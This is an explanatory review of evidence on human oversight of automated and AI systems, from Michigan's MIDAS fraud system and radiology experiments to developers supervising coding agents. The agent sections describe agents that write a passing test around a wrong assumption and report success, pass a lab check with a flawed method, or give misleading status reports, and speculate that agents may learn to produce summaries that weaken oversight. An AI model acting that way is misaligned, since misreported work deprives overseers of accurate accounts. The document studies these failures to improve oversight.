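The state of Michigan has published separate figures for MIDAS, its automated unemployment fraud system, with and without human involvement. They cover decisions made between October 2013 and August 2015 that the accused people didn't appeal, and they appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017):

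| How the agency reached the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figure of 85% is preferable to the better-known 93% that Crootof and colleagues give for the computer's decisions. The 93% comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had cleared 20,965 of the first 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

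Across both groups, most of the people cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the state owed the person money. Intent matters a great deal to someone facing a fraud penalty, and comparing wage records by computer is a poor way to determine it.

In the computer-only cases no link in the oversight cycle broke, because the agency had left out the overseer. The investigated cases are more instructive. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement:

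- In 72%, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter.
- In 15%, it obtained new information by contacting the person again.
- In 7.5%, it had received relevant information after making its decision.
- In 5%, it found that it hadn't overpaid the person at all.
- In the remaining 0.5%, the state's hearing system sent the case back.

Suppose a woman earns $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining seven weeks. Averaging her wages over all 13 weeks gives about $462 a week, so she wrongly appears to have worked while claiming to be unemployed. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this averaging.

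The main failure was therefore in interpretation. The agency had a correct figure for the quarter but treated it as evidence about particular weeks, and staff involvement didn't prevent the false findings. Careful reviewers give little protection when they apply the same faulty rule as the computer. In another 22.5% of the reversals, the failure came earlier, because the information that would have cleared the person hadn't arrived or nobody had obtained it.

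It is also unclear how much reviewing took place. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) reports that these cases had "involvement by agency staff and contact with the claimant", which could mean a thorough investigation or a single letter. The gap between 85% and 44% doesn't resolve this either, because the comparison wasn't controlled.

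The agency stopped making fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015, and by August 2017 it was refunding more than $20.8 million. According to the University of Michigan (2024), people the system had wrongly accused waited nearly nine years for a further $20 million settlement.

### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can be blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish's examples include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

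The two radiologists who have less than a minute per scan are in this position. They sign every report, so a patient's lawyer would probably start with them, although the hospital chose the staffing and the vendor built the AI.

The Uber case is harder to classify. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to this order. He agrees with the NTSB that repeating the same route so often would inevitably dull an operator's vigilance, and finds it inexplicable that the report still puts the operator first. He thinks the phrase "automation complacency" encourages this mistake by treating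 the fault as a mental failing of the operator.

Green's point about the job is strong, but the operator had some control. She had working brakes, a clear view and enough time, and watching a television show is worse than letting one's attention drift. She was therefore only partly a moral crumple zone. Her conduct helps explain the crash, but one distracted person was enough to cause it partly because of Uber's choices. If Uber had replaced her, the new operator would have had the same dull task, and still no one would have been watching the recordings.

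### What the AI Act requires about automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine what this obliges anyone to do. As far as they know, Article 14 is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. This fits the psychology better than a reading that requires only awareness of the bias. If automation bias is mainly a problem of attention, a radiologist can know all about it and still fall into it on her 90th scan. But Article 14 mentions only awareness when it addresses the bias, and a court might decide that lawmakers meant no more than that. On the narrowest reading, the company that sells the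 scan reader could comply by printing a warning in the manual.

The Act also places the explicit duty on the provider, who controls only some of the causes. The provider of a radiology system designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital that deploys it decides how many scans each radiologist reads, which affects how tired she gets. Laux and Ruschemeier think it plausible that deployers share the duty where they control the causes, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support. However, Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

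A breach of the duty could lead to a substantial fine but would be difficult to prove. One missed bleed doesn't show automation bias, since the radiologist might have missed it without the AI. Re-running her work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could study the instructions, the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps showing sixty approvals in ten minutes would be fairly persuasive evidence. In hiring or court proceedings, experts may not even agree on which decision would have been correct.

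Naming only one bias could also lead providers to overcorrect. A vendor worried about automation bias might design a screen that encourages radiologists to distrust the AI. The hospital and its patients would then be harmed when radiologists override correct readings. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that lawmakers may have accepted this risk because they preferred human error to handing decisions to machines. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on automation bias and related biases, so that the required measures can change as the evidence does.

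They also point to a gap in the Act's coverage. Some systems on its list of sensitive uses aren't classed as high-risk if the provider judges that they pose no significant risk, for instance because they aren't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. But automation bias can give such a system far more influence than its provider intended, and the duty to make overseers aware of the bias doesn't apply, because it covers only high-risk systems.

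Data protection law is stricter about formal approval. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the lender's final decision rested decisively on the automated score, even though a person could decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could meet the AI Act's requirements on oversight and awareness and still be making automated decisions under Article 22. A loan officer who has read the warning about automation bias but still follows the score every time may not count as a human decision-maker.

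## How often do people catch AI errors, and what helps?

The radiologist who caught 80% of the AI's errors was a hypothetical example. In experiments, real professionals have caught from about 20% to about 90% of the AI's errors, depending on who they were, what else they knew and how convincing the error looked.

### An AI that got steadily worse

In a randomised experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. According to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

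In the final block the AI was wrong every time, so physicians could answer correctly only by overruling it. Those who saw the AI's answer first did so in 65% of cases, compared with 52% for those who had to form their own view first. Both groups caught more than half of the errors, but an AI that is always wrong ought to be the easiest kind to distrust. The researchers had made the block harder by mismatching the audio and visual cues.

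Few physicians realised that the system itself had failed. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that it had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly. Some of the others must have rejected wrong answers without concluding anything about the AI. In a hospital, their patients would have received the right diagnosis, but nobody would have reported the fault to the vendor. The researchers recommend that organisations look for patterns across thousands of decisions, which no single physician can see.

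This laboratory task tested one diagnostic skill, and 38% of participants were still in training. The researchers call their results initial evidence. The AI also failed much more abruptly than most systems do in practice, which probably made the decline easier to notice.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared right and wrong suggestions more directly. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from a new AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

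| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates held in the example hospital, inexperienced radiologists would correct about 10 of the 50 wrong readings a day, and very experienced ones about 23. We have no strong reason to expect exactly these numbers, because the suggestions in the study did not come from a real AI and were wrong six times as often as those in the example hospital.

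Some of these radiologists might have misjudged the same mammograms without any suggestion, but wrong advice can also make people less accurate. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below baseline.

### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

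The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals correct unfair recommendations. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much money to return to a lender in a trust game.

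The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some worked alone, some with the fair AI and some with the generic AI. The researchers told those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how much each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

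The professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women instead. The fair AI removed the gender gap but not the preference for Germans.

The professionals often rejected the AI's advice, though. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to disregard an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. In signal detection terms, the professionals had poor sensitivity, because they rejected bad advice no more often than good advice. A general instruction to be more sceptical would therefore have done little for the women.

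The payments complicate this result. Professionals earned more when the person they chose performed well, and the generic models predicted performance with about 91% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for the fair models. Correcting the discrimination could therefore cost them money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they represented their employer's perspective and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. The researchers had already pointed out the discrimination, so the experiment tested what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions at least as much as the ability to notice a problem.

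Participants also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance, and also recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Both suggestions are sensible, but the experiment didn't test either.

### Do people and AI do better together?

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The gap was 0.23 on the Hedges' g scale, meaning that the difference between the two averages was 0.23 times the spread of the scores. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination tended to do better than people alone, but when the AI was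 better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers and almost no overlap with the earlier set. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

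Only 171 of the results also included the AI working alone. In those, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). Newer AI has evidently not solved this problem, although the two meta-analyses are too imprecise to show that the problem has got worse.

When people check an AI's outputs, the people and AI together do worse than the AI alone if the people's overrides spoil more outputs than they fix. But many of these experiments involved writing or other creative work, and some measured speed, so they provide little evidence about how often people catch dangerous errors. A hospital might also accept lower average accuracy in exchange for fewer missed bleeds.

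The results also varied greatly between experiments. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. In an exploratory analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. This finding is useful for designing oversight, but the comparison can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

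### Child-welfare staff who received wrong scores

The best evidence that people can compensate for a faulty system comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20. When the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

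The county later discovered that a technical fault had sometimes made database queries return zeros in place of a family's real history, so the tool had shown workers some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) analyzed 11,802 referrals, recalculating the scores and comparing them with the workers' decisions.

Workers coped well with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have had the mandatory label at roughly the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

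Later outcomes support their choices. When workers investigated cases in the 11 to 15 range whose scores were too low, the agency accepted more than half of the families for services, compared with 15% for the other cases in that range.

Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases that the tool marked as mandatory, and still investigated 57% of those it marked by mistake. The need for a supervisor's approval may explain part of this.

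The workers paid some attention to the tool. After its launch, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the mandatory label, up from 58%, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%.

It is less clear that the workers recognised the wrong scores as wrong. A worker who has heard an alarming call and read a long file might investigate whatever the score, without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs. Why a worker decided to investigate makes no difference to the child, but it matters a great deal to the county, because good decisions on individual cases had left the fault in place. Similarly, the physicians in the heart-sound experiment overruled an AI without reporting that it had failed.

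The study is retrospective, many of the score errors were small, and a recalculated score is a better prediction but can still be wrong about a family. The study's main strength is that it examines real decisions that trained hotline staff made about children. An experiment could hardly reproduce these conditions, because researchers would have to give staff false scores on purpose.

### Pathologists, and two ways to count

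Pathologists in two recent studies rarely replaced a correct judgment with an AI's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples before and after seeing an AI's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice moved their estimate from the correct side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side. Correct advice moved it to the correct side in 29, so by this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

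*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of AI-assisted lung pathology in which pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI prediction in 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so pathologists harmfully adopted its prediction 10% of the time when it was wrong.

The second figure is more useful to an overseer, because a hospital whose AI is nearly always right can report very few harmful adoptions even if its staff accept every suggestion. The 7% in *Stuck on Suggestions* is also a share of all assessments, so the rate among wrong suggestions was higher if any suggestions were right. The 10% does not mean that the lung pathologists caught the other 90%, since they may have got some of those cases wrong with or without the AI.

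### Why the results differ

Access to independent information probably explains much of the contrast. The hotline workers could listen to the call and open the original records, which the fault hadn't affected. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw only the characteristics that the AI also received, and couldn't watch an interview or phone a reference. A radiologist is in between, because she looks at the same images as the AI but can also read the patient's history.

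The appearance of the error matters too. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. They answered alone first, then saw a language model's answer with citations, rated whether each source supported it, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows what happened when the physician and the model disagreed in a way that mattered:

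| Situation | No citation seemed to support the model | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician switched | 34% (17 of 50) | 77% (93 of 121) |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician held firm | 92% (23 of 25) | 35% (8 of 23) |

Relying on the citations was reasonable, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% of the rest. The risk came from the few wrong answers that had a plausible source, where physicians abandoned a correct answer 15 times out of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources, so a doctor who already found the model persuasive may have judged its citations more favorably.

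The mammogram results show that experience helps, but even the very experienced radiologists in that study corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found a much larger advantage for residents with more training, though it had only 20 residents and used written cases instead of images. The kind of experience may also matter. Allegheny's staff had learned to make decisions from the raw records before they had the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired afterwards would do as well.

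The evidence on whether more time helps is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often experts switched to a wrong answer, but when they did switch, their estimates were further from the truth under time pressure. De-Arteaga and colleagues believe having time to inspect the records helped the hotline workers. Extra time presumably helps most when people have independent information to look up.

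### Explanations

An explanation seems an obvious remedy, since an overseer who can follow the AI's reasoning might find the flaw in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in different formats:

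| Format of the advice | Cases the model got right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 13 of 20 with its first choice, 16 with any of the five | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | +12.2 points |

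The step-by-step format also scored 7.2 points higher than the diagnosis alone. Some of that gain may come from better advice rather than better checking, because the model got one more of the 20 cases right with that format, which could add up to 5 points.

More surprisingly, the list of five diagnoses brought no clear benefit, even though doctors compile such lists themselves to avoid fixing on one answer too early. It also raised the risk of following incorrect advice, according to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade press report on the trial.

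Other experiments are less encouraging about explanations in general. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. It also cites work in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

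*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a way to reconcile these results by proposing that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises the evidence from five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task unaided.

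When the hospital's AI reports a bleed and highlights the spot, a radiologist can check it in seconds. But if the AI misses a bleed, it highlights nothing, and she has to search the whole scan. The explanation therefore helps her catch false alarms quickly but doesn't help her find missed bleeds, which are the more dangerous errors.

### Confidence scores and warning lights

An overseer can use a confidence score to decide which AI outputs to check more closely. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

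The design combined a general cue showing ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a red, amber or green rating for each case. Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That is a useful gain, and it came on top of the AI training both groups had. But the trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The rating was the average judgment of three language models from different families, not ChatGPT's confidence in its own answer, so it worked more like a panel of second opinions. Such a panel would show a green light for a wrong answer if its models made the same mistake.

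Another difficulty is that a larger share of warnings are false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a warning light turns red for 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. When half of the answers are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights are justified. In the hospital, where 5% of readings are wrong, only 30% would be, and radiologists might soon learn to ignore the light.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

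*Cognitive forcing* designs interrupt automatic acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by making people commit to a judgment before they see it. Early evidence was favourable. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people in which three forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. People who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

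However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* notes that forcing also made people less willing to accept correct predictions. If so, it may have done more to make people reject predictions in general than to help them tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

Results with professionals have been disappointing. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians who judged first did 13 points worse in the final block than those who saw the AI first, though with only 48 participants, some of that gap could be chance. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians recorded their own answer first, but they still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to back the model.

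*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared showing physicians the AI's opinion before and after they gave their own, in a randomised trial with 70 American physicians and a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. Both groups beat the 75% that physicians scored with conventional resources, but neither beat the AI alone, which scored at least 87%.

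This trial measured average performance with a good AI and included no planted mistakes, so it can't show which order is better for catching errors. Physicians in the second group pasted their own answers into the system, and the transcripts suggested that these answers influenced the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent. A hospital that wants two separate opinions has to make sure each is formed without access to the other.

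### Practice on known errors

Of the four remedies, practice has the least direct evidence. Overseers would practise by looking for the mistake in cases the AI got wrong and then being told the answer. None of the trials above compared people who had done this with people who hadn't.

The mammogram experiment indirectly suggests that practice with AI errors could work. The radiologists started with ten correct suggestions, which taught them to trust the system, so starting with some errors might teach caution. But seeing errors is not enough, because most physicians in the heart-sound experiment didn't say that the AI had got worse, even though they met more and more errors. Practice probably needs feedback, which the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also said they lacked.

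A related idea is to make people aware of their own biases before they start. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. The effect is modest and concerns the overseer's prejudices more than the AI's mistakes.

A trial of whether practice helps people catch AI errors would have to test them on new errors, at a realistic rate, and count how many correct outputs they reject. That count is needed because a radiologist who has just spent an hour on scans that the AI misread may catch more errors the next morning simply by suspecting every reading.

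## Can people oversee AI agents that act over many steps?

An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems, so a mistake in its third step can spoil everything that follows. By contrast, the hospital's scan reader produces 1,000 readings a day, and a mistake about one scan has no effect on the next. Most of the evidence on overseeing agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them widely.

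### Errors that carry forward

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Half of the errors occurred before the run was 18% complete. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, did the tracing and rated its own confidence as high in only 38 cases. The study also covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from an early mistake.

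Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker where to find some code. It sent the question to the wrong person, and for the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer who read only those reports would have had little reason to suspect a mistake. An agent's own account is often the easiest evidence to read, but it includes whatever the agent has got wrong.

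Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that stop switches and rollbacks, which restore an earlier state, may not work for agents that take irreversible actions or act faster than people can follow. One person may also supervise several agents. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four sessions open and checks in when he needs to, so the other agents keep working while he reads one agent's work.

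### One coding task

Suppose a programmer at the hospital asks a coding agent to make the radiologists' reading list show a warning beside any blurred scan. She can step in at several points:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the programmer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Nothing yet | Keep it away from patient records and confine it to a test copy of the software |
| Plan | Proposes which parts of the software to change | Approve, reject or amend the plan |
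| Work | Reads files, edits code and runs commands | Approve single commands, watch the log, interrupt |
| Report | Announces that the warning works and the tests pass | Review the code and try the feature herself |
| After release | Nothing, unless she gives it another task | Look out for faults and withdraw the change |

The scanner records blur on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent assumes a scale from 0 to 100 and sets the warning to appear above 50. The warning will therefore never appear. The agent then writes a test with an invented score of 80, and when the test passes, the agent reports success.

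Approving the commands one at a time wouldn't help, because permission prompts are meant to catch unsafe actions, and here every command is safe to run but the code is wrong. The programmer might catch the mistake in the plan, if the plan mentions the scale, or in the log, if she happens to be watching. Her best chance is probably to try the finished feature on a real blurred scan.

People usually let the agent decide how to carry out a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, as classified by a model. Each message from the user led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

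### How developers oversee their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All of them used agents at work at least once a week, and 12 used them daily. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's work, and the researchers identified four kinds of oversight:

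- setting instructions and limits in advance, such as a list of things the agent must never delete
- planning with the agent, often by breaking a large task into small pieces that they could test separately
- monitoring the agent while it worked
- reviewing the result afterwards

The first two happen before the agent starts the task, so they are closer to what Manheim and Homewood call control. Dhanorkar and colleagues point out that developers did this work partly to prevent failures they had seen before, but don't propose redefining oversight to include it.

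Developers rarely monitored agents in real time, and most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning. The researchers suspect this was because the tasks were small and finished quickly. When developers did notice trouble, they often noticed it from an indirect sign, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent midway didn't always work, and one developer had to stop, rewrite the instructions and start again.

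The developers talked most about review. One read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Another was content to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code. One took quite a while to work out how to change a font size. Each correction also required another full review because the agent might have changed something else.

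To save time, the developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier.

Someone could use all four shortcuts and still miss the hospital's faulty warning. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations, and people probably couldn't use these tools productively without some of them. But the interviews can't show how many errors the shortcuts miss. The earlier experiment with 36 programmers suggests that they do miss some, because the programmers who missed silent defects had often relied on generic checks.

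The interviews also show how people worked with small tasks in mid-2025. By August 2026, Anthropic was promoting Claude Code for tasks that run for hours, which leave much more to review at the end.

### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic has published the most detailed usage figures, all from its own products. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between a user's message and the next time it stops), compared with 5% for newer users.

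Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32%). But people who let an agent run have more occasion to interrupt it, experienced users may take on harder tasks, and nobody counted the errors that either group missed.

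Oversight also seems to decrease as tasks get more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate may reflect approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve, but a perfect overseer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were safe. Testing whether users check the commands requires showing them one they should refuse.

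Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

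One reason for caution is that Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make the automated check its default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files are at risk. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, in which case fatigue explains only part of the decline. Even so, real users would have to catch dangerous commands at several times the testers' rate to catch half of them.

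### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in three steps that "oversight degrades the overseer". First, users get tired because they have to pursue a goal and supervise the agent at the same time, while approving a stream of prompts. Second, over months, users have fewer occasions to look for evidence or solve problems unaided, so they lose the skills that oversight requires. Third, developers may train agents on the approvals of these weakened overseers, which would teach the agents to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries that weaken oversight further.

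The evidence for these steps is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the first, with the reservation about fast clickers. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research about older automation and chatbots, and on developers' accounts of their own experience. They cite a study that measured weaker brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but those people were writing, not supervising an agent. The colonoscopy studies are more relevant, but their results conflict on whether doctors lose skill at all.

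The third step is a hypothesis. The paper cites evidence that people prefer and trust models that flatter them, which makes the feedback loop plausible, but no study has yet tracked an agent through it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while keeping track of a plan. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is difficult, but it doesn't show that people get worse at it with practice. The distinction matters because a tired overseer needs a break or fewer prompts, while one who has lost skill needs regular work without the agent.

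A loss of skill would be harmful. In the sessions Anthropic analysed where something went wrong, users whom a model rated as experts in the task still reached a verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices.

The paper lists many possible remedies, including enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and asking overseers to record their own view before they see the agent's, but it doesn't test them on people overseeing agents. Recording one's own view first has had disappointing results with doctors, so organisations shouldn't assume that every remedy works.

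### *The Oversight Fallacy*

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh put more of the blame on organisations. They argue that effective oversight of agents requires knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over how it works, and timely intervention. Developers tend to provide for intervention, with pause buttons and approval prompts, because these are easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. A person who can't tell when to intervene may still be blamed for a failure.

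These conditions resemble the causal power and epistemic access that Sterz and colleagues require of any overseer. The report's main contribution is its examples. Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, who studies how AI is changing scientific practice, observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the true average, so the answer passed the laboratory's test. The scientists discovered the problem only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

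In another example, a system of five agents had to find which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Checking it at an ordinary reading speed would take about half an hour, probably longer than looking up the answer.

The fruit-fly case is good evidence that checking the final output isn't enough. It also shows that oversight can succeed, since experts with time and access to the records found the fault. But the laboratory was testing agents, and its staff didn't watch them continuously, so the fieldwork provides little evidence about whether people could catch such a fault while the agent was working. Passi also co-wrote the developer study and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, so the three works are less independent than they may appear.

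### Fewer approvals and firmer limits

Neither critique concludes that people should stop overseeing agents. Mitchell and colleagues want to save the overseer's attention for decisions that need it, for example by having the agent finish a unit of work and present all its changes together.

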